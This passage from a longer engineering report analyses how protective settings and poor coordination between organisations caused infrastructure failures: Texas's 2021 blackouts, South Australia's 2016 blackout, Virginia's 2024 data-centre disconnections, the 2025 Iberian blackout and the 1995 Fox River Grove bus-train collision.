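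The gas facilities missing from the protected list may deserve more weight, though, because frozen power stations did not need gas, which hid part of the fuel shortage. If more stations had been ready for the cold, they would have competed for the same reduced supply, and each gas site without power would have mattered more.

### Why nobody noticed the gaps

Gas companies had to file a form to put their facilities on the protected list. Many did not file it or had never heard of it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021). Oncor and other utilities therefore lacked good lists of critical sites and had to scramble during the storm to restore power to gas facilities.

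Todd Staples, president of the Texas Oil and Gas Association, blamed ERCOT, saying that it had communicated poorly about the form and that the form itself stated, "It is not intended to apply to field services", according to E&E News' *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*. If he is right, companies that ran wells could reasonably have thought the form did not apply to them, and better reminders would not have completed the lists. Choose Energy, an electricity comparison website, reports the association's count that only 60 gas sites had critical status during the storm.

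The Railroad Commission of Texas oversees gas companies and the Public Utility Commission oversees electric utilities, so no single regulator was responsible for both. On 12 February the Railroad Commission issued an emergency order that moved power stations up to second place for gas deliveries, behind homes, hospitals and similar users. The order covered gas deliveries, so it did not protect the electricity supply to the sites producing the gas.

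ERCOT did not know about a critical site unless the site had notified its utility, and it did not anticipate that load shedding would reduce the gas supply. Each year the utilities told the Public Utility Commission how many critical customers they had in each class. No one could tell from these counts that a gas plant was missing without comparing them with a separate list of gas plants.

ERCOT cancelled its load-shedding drills for winter 2020 because of the pandemic, but the drills might not have revealed the problem anyway. In a quarterly test at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator to the north, utilities receive a simulated order to cut load, enter the amount and send back a reply. This tests whether orders get through, but testing the protected list would mean tracing each circuit to its customers and finding out what the power stations need from those customers.

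Investigators had already identified the danger after a cold spell in February 2011, when they named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. They advised utilities to review which gas facilities were critical. By 2021, several utilities in SPP's region had excluded gas sites from their load-shedding lists, so the precaution was practical. Others there had not, and one rural utility cut power to some oil and gas wells and received no inquiries about it.

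A gas facility on the protected list could still have switched itself off during the storm, because ERCOT also pays large users to reduce their consumption in emergencies. Power Magazine's *ERCOT Program Cut Natural Gas Supply During Winter Storm* reports that this programme cut off part of the gas supply. ERCOT said that it did not know what types of facilities were in the programme.

### New rules and the winter of 2026

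ERCOT's *Application for Critical Load Serving Electric Generation and Cogeneration*, posted on 18 March 2021, required gas companies to send a separate form to each utility that served them. In June, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which required the two state commissions to decide together which gas facilities are critical. Section 38.074 of the Texas Utilities Code (2021) also requires rules that give these facilities priority during load shedding but let each utility choose among them. Only facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify, because supplying power to a frozen well does little good. A committee also had to map the whole electricity supply chain, including its gas suppliers.

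In October 2021, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Notice to Operators* (2021) still urged companies to file the old form. By December, more than 1,000 facilities had registered, according to the trade association.

Each circuit added to the protected list leaves fewer to share the outages. In the earlier example, protecting another 5% of demand would leave 30% to rotate, and a cut of 28% would keep those circuits off for 93% of the time. STEC, an electricity cooperative in South Texas, argued for separate tiers so that utilities could distinguish gas sites that are essential to homes and power stations from those that are merely important. Bluebonnet, another Texas cooperative, warns critical customers that they may still lose power in rotating outages and advises them to plan for backup generators.

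FERC and NERC recommended changing the national reliability standards to protect critical gas sites from manual and automatic load shedding. They also wanted to bar those sites from programmes that pay customers to cut demand, and to keep relay circuits out of manual cuts except as a last resort. To address freezing, which was the larger problem, FERC approved standards in August 2021 that would require generator owners to have cold-weather plans from April 2023. The inquiry recommended also requiring owners to identify and protect the components most likely to freeze.

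FERC and NERC reviewed the storms of January and February 2026 in a report published that September, and found no significant disruption to gas or electricity and only moderate falls in gas production, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026). They credited better preparation, the new cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the US energy secretary. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, adds that transfers of power between regions helped avoid planned blackouts. T&D World reports that generator outages were smaller than in earlier winter storms but about as large as in January 2025.

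Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports 26 energy emergency alerts during the main storm, two of them at the highest level. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called it a near miss and noted that the weather was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand. Better winter preparation probably lowered the risk of another disaster like that of 2021. But operators ordered no power cuts in January 2025 or early 2026, so neither winter tested whether the new lists protect the right gas sites.

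## South Australia 2016, Virginia 2024 and Iberia 2025: settings that disconnected equipment too soon

During the Texas storm, generators could disconnect if the frequency stayed too low for nine minutes. That limit was a ride-through setting, which sets how large, long or frequent a disturbance equipment must endure before it disconnects. In South Australia in 2016, overly sensitive settings stopped wind turbines that the state needed, and a statewide blackout followed within seconds. In Virginia in 2024, a similar setting disconnected data centres from the grid. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, power stations disconnected because the voltage was too high. Conventional controls with no learned components triggered these shutdowns and disconnections.

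### Depth, duration and number of dips

When a damaged power line touches the ground or another wire, a very large current flows and the voltage drops across the surrounding network. Circuit breakers usually disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. If every nearby generator shut down during the dip, a small fault would become a power shortage, so grid rules require generators to stay connected through dips of a specified depth and duration. One type of turbine in South Australia can stay connected when the voltage falls to 5% of normal for 300 milliseconds, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in eastern and southern Australia.

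Some equipment also has a counter that records each dip below a threshold voltage and disconnects the equipment after *N* dips within a time *T*. In a wind turbine, each dip strains the tower and drive train and heats resistors that need time to cool, so a series of dips can do damage that a single one would not. The counter limits this damage, and its settings are priority values because they determine when protecting the turbine takes precedence over supplying the grid.

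The threshold affects the count as much as *N* does. In AEMO's example, the voltage dips three times, by 15%, 20% and 25%. A turbine that responds when voltage falls to 90% of normal counts three dips, while one that responds at 80% counts two.

A single faulty line can cause several voltage dips. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line after a pause (called reclosing). If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen.

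### South Australia, 28 September 2016

Just before the blackout, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts. Wind farms supplied 883, gas-fired stations 330, and two links from the neighbouring state of Victoria the other 613. Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h then damaged three transmission lines. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, half an hour ahead of local time, and the voltages are those at Davenport, a substation in the north of the network.

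| Time | Event | Voltage, % of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Fault on a local line in Adelaide, which recloses | 85 |
| 16:17:33 | Fault on the Brinkworth–Templers West line, which stays out | 60 |
| 16:17:59 | Fault on the Davenport–Belalie line, which recloses | 40 |
| 16:18:08 | Second fault on that line, which stays out; five wind farms start cutting output | 40 |
| 16:18:13 | Fault on the Davenport–Mt Lock line | 40 |
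| 16:18:14 | That line recloses onto the fault and then stays out | 40 |
| 16:18:15.1 | Four more wind farms cut output | – |
| 16:18:15.8 | The main link to Victoria disconnects | – |
| 16:18:16 | Statewide blackout | – |

The turbines at the first five farms, all made by Suzlon, had counters that stopped them at the third dip within two minutes. The counters did not include the dip at 16:16:46 because it was too shallow, so they reached three at 16:18:08. Three farms at Hornsdale and Snowtown had a higher limit and stopped at the sixth dip. The turbines at the ninth farm, Mt Millar, cut their output to zero during any deep dip and recovered slowly afterwards, without a counter stopping them.

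The nine farms together lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. AEMO attributed only about 35 megawatts of the loss to turbines shutting down in high winds. The turbines had ridden through each voltage dip, as designed, until the counters cut their output.

Power from Victoria immediately rose to fill the gap. The flow on the main link, the Heywood interconnector, reached about 900 megawatts, and the generators in the two states began to fall out of step. A protective relay detected this and disconnected the link about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farms had cut their output. This left South Australia about 1,000 megawatts short, more than half its demand.

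Automatic load shedding should have rebalanced the grid. The scheme started at 49 hertz and should have disconnected all its assigned customers by the time the frequency reached 47.5. But the frequency was falling at about 6 hertz per second, so it took only

(49 − 47.5) ÷ 6 = 0.25 seconds

to cross that range. The relays and breakers needed between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds to operate. AEMO's simulations indicated that the scheme could reliably stop a fall of up to 3 hertz per second. Below 47 hertz the remaining generators disconnected too, as the rules allowed.

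About 850,000 customers lost power. By midnight AEMO and the network owner, ElectraNet, had restored 80% to 90% of the demand they could reach, but the last customers waited until 11 October for crews to bypass the fallen lines.

### Why the operator's models had no counter

AEMO learned of the counters only after the blackout. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2016), an earlier version of AEMO's findings, explains that the wind farms had not disclosed the counters when they connected to the grid, and that neither AEMO's operating models nor its planning models included them.

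A company that wants to connect a wind farm gives AEMO a computer model of it. AEMO then simulates faults under different conditions, usually choosing the faults that cause the deepest voltage dips and take longest to clear. This makes sense for conventional power stations, where the main danger is that one severe fault will throw the generator out of step. But a simulation with a single dip cannot trigger a counter set to three, even if the model includes the counter. The models of these wind farms did not include it, so the simulated turbines would have kept running through any number of dips.

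Physical tests did not reveal the counters either. To test a whole wind farm, engineers would have to cause a real fault on the grid, which could damage equipment or cut off customers. AEMO therefore relied mainly on recordings of naturally occurring faults, and it knew of no earlier case of a wind farm failing after repeated dips. Some European manufacturers test single turbines with artificial dips, but as far as AEMO knew, nobody had used that method for six dips within two minutes.

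Some owners did not know about the counters. The energy company AGL ran four of the farms that stopped first, near Hallett. Suzlon had designed the counters and chosen their settings, and AGL knew about neither, according to the Federal Court judgment by Besanko (2022), in *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd*. The owner of the fifth farm had not known either, White (2021) found in *Australian Energy Regulator v Pacific Hydro Clements Gap Pty Ltd*.

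Australian rules required the owners to get written approval from ElectraNet and AEMO for protection settings like these, and the owners breached the rules by not doing so. But neither the rules nor the performance standards for these five farms specified how many dips a turbine had to ride through, so a turbine that stopped at the third dip did not violate any explicit limit. The missing number was a specification error, and an approval process could have exposed it only if someone had known to submit the setting.

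At Snowtown, by contrast, Siemens had set the counters to stop the turbines at the sixth dip within 30 minutes. The Federal Court of Australia found that this limit was lower than the farm's connection agreement provided for. On that reading, the setting was a configuration error. Across four court cases, the owners agreed to penalties totalling about A$6.2 million.

The counters also made it possible for more generation to fail at once than AEMO had planned for. The largest loss it was prepared for in South Australia that afternoon was about 260 megawatts, from a group of wind farms at Lake Bonney. Farms that share a turbine model can all stop for the same reason, even when they are many kilometres apart and have different owners. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that were assumed to fail independently. AEMO later recommended considering a separate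 process for risks that arise from one type of generator.

### What the new settings changed

From 3 October, AEMO limited the combined output of the affected wind farms so that the grid could survive losing all of them at once. It relaxed the limit as the owners changed their settings.

The changes were quick because the manufacturers found that the turbines could safely withstand more dips. On about 4 October, Suzlon raised the limits at Clements Gap to 15, 17 or 20 dips within two minutes, depending on the turbine. By 10 October, Siemens had changed Snowtown's counters to allow 20 dips within two hours. The Hallett farms took until December, and their new counters stopped the turbines at the seventh dip within two minutes. Under any of these settings, the turbines would have kept running through all six dips in September.

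On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds. All the Suzlon wind farms in operation stayed connected. AEMO thought some or all of their turbines would probably have stopped under the old settings.

Some risk remained because several other farms could endure only ten dips within 30 minutes, and ElectraNet had once recorded 11 faults in that time. AEMO considered it unlikely that the farms would reach their limits together, since the faults would probably not all be close enough to trigger every counter. AEMO still did not know how many dips the turbines at three farms could endure.

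AEMO also simulated the September storm without the sudden loss of wind power. In the simulation, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria even when AEMO removed a fourth damaged line and another 200 megawatts of wind generation. This is good evidence that the settings turned a serious storm into a statewide blackout, although AEMO could not rule out that later damage would have caused one anyway.

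No court has tested that conclusion. The energy regulator originally claimed that the counter at Clements Gap contributed to the blackout, but dropped the claim when it settled the case. The settlement is weak evidence about the counters as a group, because Clements Gap was producing only about 15 megawatts before its turbines stopped.

### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

Nearly eight years later, a similar counter disconnected customers instead of generators. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects a line from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the area served by the utility Dominion, where data centres are densely concentrated. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, according to NERC's *Incident Review* of January 2025.

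The failed arrester caused a permanent fault. The line's controls were set to try reclosing three times at each end, and most of those attempts happened at different moments. As a result, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. The breakers cleared every fault correctly.

Data centres keep running through such dips by switching to backup power. In a common design, batteries take over immediately and the building returns to grid power once the voltage recovers. Other centres use a heavy spinning flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these centres back to the grid.

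NERC learned from the owners that the controls at some data centres also count voltage dips. These controls typically switch the building to backup power after three dips within one minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it manually. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The other five dips came about 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a limit of four would have delayed the data centres' disconnection by five seconds, and a limit of five would have kept them on the grid. NERC did not report whether their equipment could have safely withstood that many dips.

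The utility could also have changed the reclosing sequence. If the first three dips had been spread over more than a minute, the typical counter would not have triggered at the third. NERC recommended that utilities consider sensitive customers when setting these sequences. Neither setting was obviously wrong by itself. Quick reclosing restores a line soon after a temporary fault, and data centre operators have reason to distrust a supply that fails three times within a minute.

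The two counters were very similar, but they had opposite effects on the balance between supply and demand:

| | Suzlon turbines in South Australia | Data centres in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Third dip within 120 seconds | Typically third dip within 60 seconds |
| Cause of the dips | Several lines damaged by tornadoes | Repeated reclosing of one faulty line |
| Immediate effect | Loss of supply | Loss of demand |
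| What it protected | Turbine machinery | Computers and cooling equipment |
| Outcome | Contributed to a statewide blackout | Frequency and voltage rose, but no blackout |

If the Hallett turbines had used the data centres' limit, they would still have stopped at 16:18:08, because the three dips they counted came within 35 seconds. The outcomes differed mainly because South Australia depended on one main link, whereas Virginia belongs to the grid that covers most of eastern North America. There the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected equipment that had been supporting the voltage.

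Losing demand raises the voltage because less current flows through the lines. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but had not expected to lose 1,500 megawatts of demand after an ordinary fault. NERC advised utilities to require models of how large customers respond to faults and to simulate how much demand could disappear. The models will help only if they include the counters, which were missing from the Australian wind farm models.

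### NERC's follow-up in 2025 and 2026

The review left open whether NERC should register large electricity users, which would let it apply its reliability standards to them directly. In March 2025 slides titled *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) called the counter "3 strikes you're out" and listed greater industry awareness of it as a next step.

NERC held two workshops that summer and in July published a paper on the risks of large new loads, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). It then issued a formal recommendation to grid companies on how to connect, study and operate large loads. The companies had to acknowledge it by 16 September 2025 and reply in full by 28 January 2026, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. A formal recommendation requires companies to report what they are doing, but it lacks the force of a reliability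 standard.

In January 2026, NERC announced a second review, *Incident Review* (2026), which describes cryptocurrency mines that reduced their demand during ordinary faults. The action plan concluded that NERC "must act now" to reduce the risks from large computing loads.

Another 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid in Dominion's area on 17 February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid that includes Virginia, says the largest such event so far occurred on 22 July 2026. Power Magazine puts it at about 3 gigawatts, twice the size of the 2024 event. PJM brought supply and demand back within the permitted limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30.

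PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said that the breakers had cleared the July 2026 fault normally and that the data centres had disconnected too early. A dip counter may not have caused those disconnections, since a single dip can also make a data centre switch to backup power if its voltage limits are too narrow. In that case, raising the permitted number of dips would not help.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

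Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. No broken line or failed power station started the event.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated in two separate episodes. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage.

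Large generators can counter this by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants, however, operated at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept their reactive power in a constant proportion to their useful output. For a power factor of cos *φ*, a plant that produces *P* megawatts absorbs

*Q* = *P* × tan *φ*

megavars, the unit of reactive power. With an illustrative power factor of 0.98, tan *φ* is about 0.2. A group of plants that produces 1,000 megawatts then absorbs about 200 megavars. If its output falls to 600 megawatts, it absorbs only about 120, and the other 80 megavars stay on the grid and raise the voltage.

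The rule did not take local voltage into account. A plant that reduced its output for an ordinary reason, such as a low market price, could absorb less reactive power just when the grid needed it to absorb more. A plant in voltage-control mode instead absorbs more reactive power when it measures a high voltage, up to the limit of its equipment. On many days the difference did not matter because other power stations could hold the voltage down.

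Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to specified voltages, but the protective settings at some plants disconnected them below those limits. When such a plant disconnected, the grid lost its output and its absorption of reactive power. The lines became still more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose further, towards the levels at which other plants would disconnect.

In the minute before 12:32:57, small wind and solar plants that had been producing about 200 megawatts disconnected. Net demand on local networks also rose by about 300 megawatts, possibly because rooftop solar panels had switched off. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 megawatts of generation. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz producing more than 700 megawatts disconnected, and within about two seconds the grid lost more than 900 megawatts from plants in several provinces.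 In total, the grid lost over 2.5 gigawatts.

Spain and Portugal then lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the lines to France disconnected. Automatic load shedding operated but could not prevent the blackout. The scheme was designed for a shortage of power, when cutting customers off helps to stop the frequency falling, but this blackout began with excessive voltage. Cutting customers off also reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

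The companies and authorities involved disagree about who was responsible. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had followed its procedures, and blamed conventional power stations that had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have and plants that had disconnected too early. The large generating companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few stations that could control the voltage that day, and that their plants had disconnected to protect themselves from a grid already out of control. In June 2025 a Spanish government inquiry found fault with both sides.

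The regulator, the CNMC, was part of the dispute because it approves the rules on voltage control. Red Eléctrica had proposed years earlier that wind and solar plants should help control the voltage actively. The CNMC approved new rules for this in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout.

ENTSO-E's technical findings help distinguish two kinds of mistake, though they do not determine legal liability, and Red Eléctrica is a member of the association. A plant that kept to its fixed power factor was doing what the rules required, so its contribution to the rising voltage came from a specification error. A plant that disconnected below the required voltage had a configuration error if its owner had set the protection wrongly. This can be hard to establish because the voltage at a plant's own equipment may differ from the voltage at its grid connection, where the legal limit usually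 applies.

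## Fox River Grove, 1995: a traffic signal and a railway crossing with mismatched timings

On the morning of 25 October 1995, a commuter express train hit a school bus at about 60 mph in Fox River Grove, Illinois. The bus had crossed the railway on Algonquin Road and stopped at a red traffic signal with its rear about three feet into the train's path. Seven students died, and 24 other passengers and the driver were hurt. The railway and the Illinois Department of Transportation (IDOT) each had equipment that worked as set, but the combination trapped the bus.

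*Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996), the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, reconstructs the timings of the traffic signal and the railway crossing. Engineers had chosen these timings by hand, whereas researchers now experiment with signal controllers that learn their timings.

### How signal preemption works

Algonquin Road crosses the tracks and ends about 45 feet later at US 14, a busy highway. Vehicles wait in this gap for the highway's traffic signal, and a queue or a long vehicle can extend back onto the railway. When a train approaches, signal preemption clears these vehicles by interrupting the traffic signal's normal cycle, stopping the conflicting traffic and showing green to the vehicles near the track.

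An electrical circuit linked the railway crossing to the traffic signal. When the railway equipment activated the crossing's lights, bell and gates, it broke the circuit, which started the signal's preemption sequence. A cut wire would also have started the sequence, so this part of the design was fail-safe.

Federal rules required a warning time of at least 20 seconds, measured from when the crossing's lights activated to when the train arrived. Pedestrian clearance time lets people already in a crosswalk finish crossing before traffic moves across their path. An IDOT technician had set it at 12 seconds, based on the width of Algonquin Road and a walking speed of 4 feet per second. The track-clearance green, which lets vehicles drive off the track, was also programmed to last 12 seconds.

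### The seconds that were left

As the train approached, the highway had a green light and pedestrians crossing Algonquin Road had a "Walk" signal. The controller had to end both before it could release the bus:

12 (pedestrian clearance) + 4.5 (yellow for the highway) + 1.5 (red in all directions) = 18 seconds.

In the NTSB's reconstruction, the railway equipment started the sequence 24 seconds before the impact. The bus's light turned green 18 seconds later, 6 seconds before the impact. With the federal minimum warning of 20 seconds, the bus would have had a green light for 2 seconds. Tests that copied the train's movements gave warning times of about 21 to 22 seconds.

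The investigators estimated that a driver takes 2.56 seconds to notice a signal change and react, and that the bus needed another 1.8 seconds to move clear. Together these take about 4.4 seconds, so any warning shorter than 22.4 seconds was too short even for a driver who was watching the signal. Nobody knows whether the actual warning was shorter than that, because the recorder that should have stored its length was broken.

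### How the margin shrank

Until 1989 there were about 80 feet between the northern rail and the highway, and a stop sign controlled the junction. IDOT then widened US 14 and took about 35 feet of railway land. The railway had raised safety concerns about a highway less than 50 feet from its tracks, but IDOT built the road as planned. The new stop line was 28.5 feet from the rail, and trains overhang the rail by about 3 feet, which left 25.5 feet for a bus more than 38 feet long. The driver pulled forward over the line and still did not clear the track. A school bus driver from another district recalled that a car and a bus had fit together in the old space. With that much room, a single bus would have been safe even with a short green light.

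IDOT installed the traffic signal in January 1990 but for almost five years could not coordinate it with neighbouring signals. As a result, the pedestrian clearance ran only if somebody had pressed the button. Otherwise, Algonquin Road got its green light 6 seconds after the railway's call. The 18-second delay was already in the program, but it would have occurred only if a pedestrian used the crossing just before a train came. A survey in May 1996 counted four pedestrians there in 12 hours.

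In October 1994 IDOT replaced the controllers, and the coordination worked. On weekdays from 5:45 am to 10 pm, the "Walk" signal came on with every green light for the highway, so the pedestrian clearance delayed the bus even when there were no pedestrians. The clearance therefore acted as a priority value that put an empty crosswalk ahead of a vehicle on the railway.

| Warning time (seconds) | Basis for the figure | Green left after a 6-second delay | Green left after an 18-second delay |
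|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Railway's setting until 11 October 1995 | 24 | 12 |
| 25 | Railway's setting from 11 October 1995 | 19 | 7 |
| 24 | NTSB's reconstruction | 18 | 6 |
| 20 | Federal minimum | 14 | 2 |

Two weeks before the crash, Union Pacific, which had taken over the railway that April, changed the setting on its equipment from 30 to 25 seconds to match its other crossings. It did not notify IDOT. The setting was only a target, because the equipment could not detect a train until it was 3,080 feet away. At 70 mph, or 102.67 feet per second, a train covers that distance in 30 seconds. The equipment needed about 4 seconds to measure the train's speed and 0.8 to activate the lights, which left

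3,080 ÷ 102.67 − 4 − 0.8 ≈ 25.2 seconds.

Under the new setting, the equipment waited one more second before starting the warning, which then lasted 24.2 seconds. For a train travelling at a steady 50 mph, the new setting shortened the warning by about five seconds.

The express that hit the bus was still gaining speed when it entered the detection zone at 64 mph, 32 seconds before the impact. By the same arithmetic, the lights would have activated about 27 seconds before the impact under the old setting, and the bus would have had about 9 seconds of green. The change may therefore have shortened the green for this bus by three seconds, although the NTSB did not make that calculation or list the new setting as a cause.

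### An error between two organisations

A vehicle at the crossing was safe only if

warning time ≥ delay before the green + time to drive clear + a margin.

The railway controlled the left side of this inequality, and IDOT's signal program and road layout determined most of the right side. The railway had to provide 20 seconds, and its equipment did so in every test after the crash. The traffic signal met its design standards and followed its program. It did not show green lights to crossing streams of traffic, which is the fault its conflict monitor detects.

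The two organisations also understood "warning time" differently. The railway guaranteed 20 seconds and set its equipment higher to allow for variation. IDOT's staff took the higher settings as the warning they would get, and believed they had 25 or 30 seconds. This was understandable, since construction drawings that the railway sent in 1991 specified 25 seconds. A 30-second warning would have left exactly enough time for the full track-clearance green. But the technician who programmed the signal in 1990 told investigators that the railway supplied no written figures when IDOT turned a signal on. He had worked from experience, which suggested 20 to 30 seconds.

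In Texas, the utilities lacked information that the gas companies held. At Fox River Grove, the two organisations had exchanged drawings and letters for years, and either could have asked the other for the missing number, but neither was responsible for adding up the times in the whole sequence. A change that was acceptable to one owner could therefore use up time the other was relying on.

The mistake was in the timing sheet that IDOT's contractor used to check the signal, so it was a specification error. IDOT had guidance that could have prevented it. The national traffic control manual, which Illinois had adopted, required a signal display that let traffic clear the tracks before the train arrived, and it allowed engineers to shorten the pedestrian clearance. IDOT's own 1988 guideline recommended running the pedestrian and vehicle clearances at the same time. Doing so would have cut the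 delay from 18 seconds to about 12 and given the bus 8 to 12 seconds of green.

### What the complaints and inspections revealed

Between 1 January and 24 September 1995, IDOT's contractor answered 12 maintenance calls about this signal and the one at nearby Lincoln Avenue. Some callers complained that Algonquin Road got no green light while the gates were down. The contractor made any necessary repairs and each time found the timing sequence "operating as programmed".

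On 18 September a train struck the rear bumper of a pickup truck waiting at the red light. The police chief suggested that the two signal systems might not be working together properly. The railway and the contractor tested both timing sequences and again found that they matched their programs, but such a test could not reveal an error in the programs. IDOT's technicians usually arranged for a railway employee to trigger the circuit by hand. No train was coming when this was done, so nobody could see how many seconds of green would remain when one arrived.

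Watching real trains could also mislead, because fast trains posed the greatest danger. Some trains stopped at the station beside the crossing, which gave drivers much longer to clear the track. After the crash, investigators measured warning times from about 20 to 155 seconds. The contractor had never inspected the signal while the 70 mph expresses were running. On 24 October, after another complaint about Lincoln Avenue, he realised that the time of day might matter, and he returned there early the next morning.

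At the same time, an IDOT engineer and the police chief were watching the Algonquin Road signal from a parked car. They had just seen traffic clear the tracks before two trains arrived, but the eastbound train had stopped at the station first. The next eastbound train was the express, which would not stop there.

In November IDOT timed the signal as trains passed, and in 34 of 66 tests vehicles had 10 seconds or less to clear the tracks. The same test, done with a stopwatch before the crash, would probably have exposed the problem. The NTSB thought the railway's recorder might also have exposed it, if the recorder had been working and maintenance staff had read it.

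### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the driver had stopped with the bus on the track because IDOT had not recognised that the waiting space was too short or that the light turned green too late before a train arrived, and because the school district had neither identified the hazard nor given its drivers instructions for it. A contributing cause was the lack of a communication system to ensure that IDOT, its contractors, the railways and the Illinois Commerce Commission, which regulates crossings, understood how the two signal systems worked together.

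The driver was a substitute who had never used this crossing. She stopped before the tracks and looked for trains, then drove up to the red light to trigger its vehicle sensor. Illinois law prohibited drivers from entering a crossing without enough room on the far side, but she told investigators that she had never considered that the bus might not fit. Tests indicated that she could not have heard the train's horn over her radio, which had a speaker beside her head. Shouts from the back made her look in the mirror at about the time the light turned green.

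The regular driver and the usual substitute both knew about the short space and always waited before the tracks for a new green light. Neither had told school officials, and the route map did not mention the problem.

A longer green would probably have made up for the driver's mistake. With the 6-second delay usual before October 1994, the light would have turned green while she waited, about 18 seconds before the impact. An instruction to stop before the tracks would have protected the bus regardless of the timing.

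### Repairs and later guidance

IDOT removed the pedestrian clearance from the preemption sequence and lengthened the track-clearance green from 12 to 17 seconds. It also added a stop line and signals before the tracks. The Commerce Commission had the railway raise its setting to 45 seconds and extend the detection zone to 3,594 feet. By the earlier calculation, a 70 mph train would then give about 30 seconds of warning, and the green light would appear after 6 seconds.

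A longer warning makes drivers wait longer, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that many drivers took risks at crossings when they had to wait more than 30 to 40 seconds for the train. Advance preemption avoids this problem because the railway alerts the traffic signal before it activates the crossing's lights.

At the NTSB's request, the states reviewed 3,360 preempted signals and corrected the timing of 52. The state-by-state list includes adjustments or upgrades at 25 crossings in Minnesota, 24 in Illinois and 3 in Arkansas, which would account for all 52. Either these three states had unusually many bad timings or the others applied a looser test.

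The NTSB also asked the US Secretary of Transportation to set up periodic joint inspections by railways and public authorities, and to require both to coordinate changes in advance. A federal task force recommended joint inspections of signal timing at least once a year. Its principal finding, according to *Accidents That Should Not Happen*, was the need for better cooperation, communication and education. These recommendations did not bind the railways or the states.

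In September 1996 the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) revised its guidance on preemption, advising both sides to notify each other of changes and analyse the whole sequence. *Guide for Determining Time Requirements for Traffic Signal Preemption*, a worksheet from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), sets out the calculation. Engineers add the longest conflicting pedestrian or vehicle phase to the equipment's reaction time, then calculate how long the queue needs to clear. At Fox River Grove, the first step alone would have taken at least 18 of the guaranteed 20 seconds.

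After the crash, the district ordered its drivers to wait before the tracks for a full green light, and North Carolina arranged for route sheets to list hazards, according to School Transportation News' *Reflection on Fox River Grove*.

The current national rules are in *Traffic Control for Railroad and Light Rail Transit Grade Crossings* (2023), part of the Federal Highway Administration's traffic control manual. States can amend the manual, as California did in Caltrans' *Flashing-light Signals, Automatic Gates, and Traffic Control Signals* (2026). The Institute of Transportation Engineers is revising its current guidance, published in 2021, to match the new manual, according to its *Traffic Signal Preemption Near Railroad Grade Crossings (MUTCD Update)*.

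Under the FHWA manual, the road authority, the railway and any regulator with authority over the crossing must approve changes to its traffic controls. A joint team must study new lanes and significant changes to nearby traffic signals. Preemption must normally give vehicles the chance to clear the track before the train arrives. At crossings with gates, the track-clearance green must last until the gate behind the vehicles is fully down, so that no one can drive onto the track after the green ends.

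The manual recommends the timing calculation but does not require it. Engineers "should" add the delay before the green, the time the queue needs to clear and the safety margin, then compare the total with how the crossing actually operates. Where the waiting space is shorter than the longest vehicle the road is designed for, they should consider an extra traffic signal before the tracks.

IDOT's road widening in 1989 and its new controllers in 1994 would probably both require a joint study today, but the railway's new setting in 1995 might not. The manual exempts maintenance and minor changes that do not harm the system's overall operation, and the organisation making a change may decide for itself whether the exemption applies. Union Pacific regarded its change as routine and believed it did not affect the 20-second minimum.

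## Backups that shared the error: a European grid controller, Hong Kong signalling and UK flight plans

Engineers protect a critical computer against breakdown by adding a standby, a second computer or channel that takes over when the first fails. This works well against random hardware faults, because two power supplies in separate rooms rarely burn out in the same hour. It does not help with a mistake in the requirements both computers follow. If they run the same program on the same input, the second gives the same wrong result as the first.

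In January 2019, a broken telecommunication line left a German grid controller working with two copies of one outdated measurement. That March, two trains collided in Hong Kong after a standby computer took over without the data it needed to keep them apart. In August 2023, a valid flight plan caused the UK's flight-plan processor to shut down, followed seconds later by its backup, although no hardware had failed. All three systems used conventional software.

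### What a second computer adds

Suppose that a computer is out of action in one hour out of 1,000, and that its standby is equally reliable. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, both computers are out together in one hour out of a million. But if 5% of failures have a cause that stops both, the probability is

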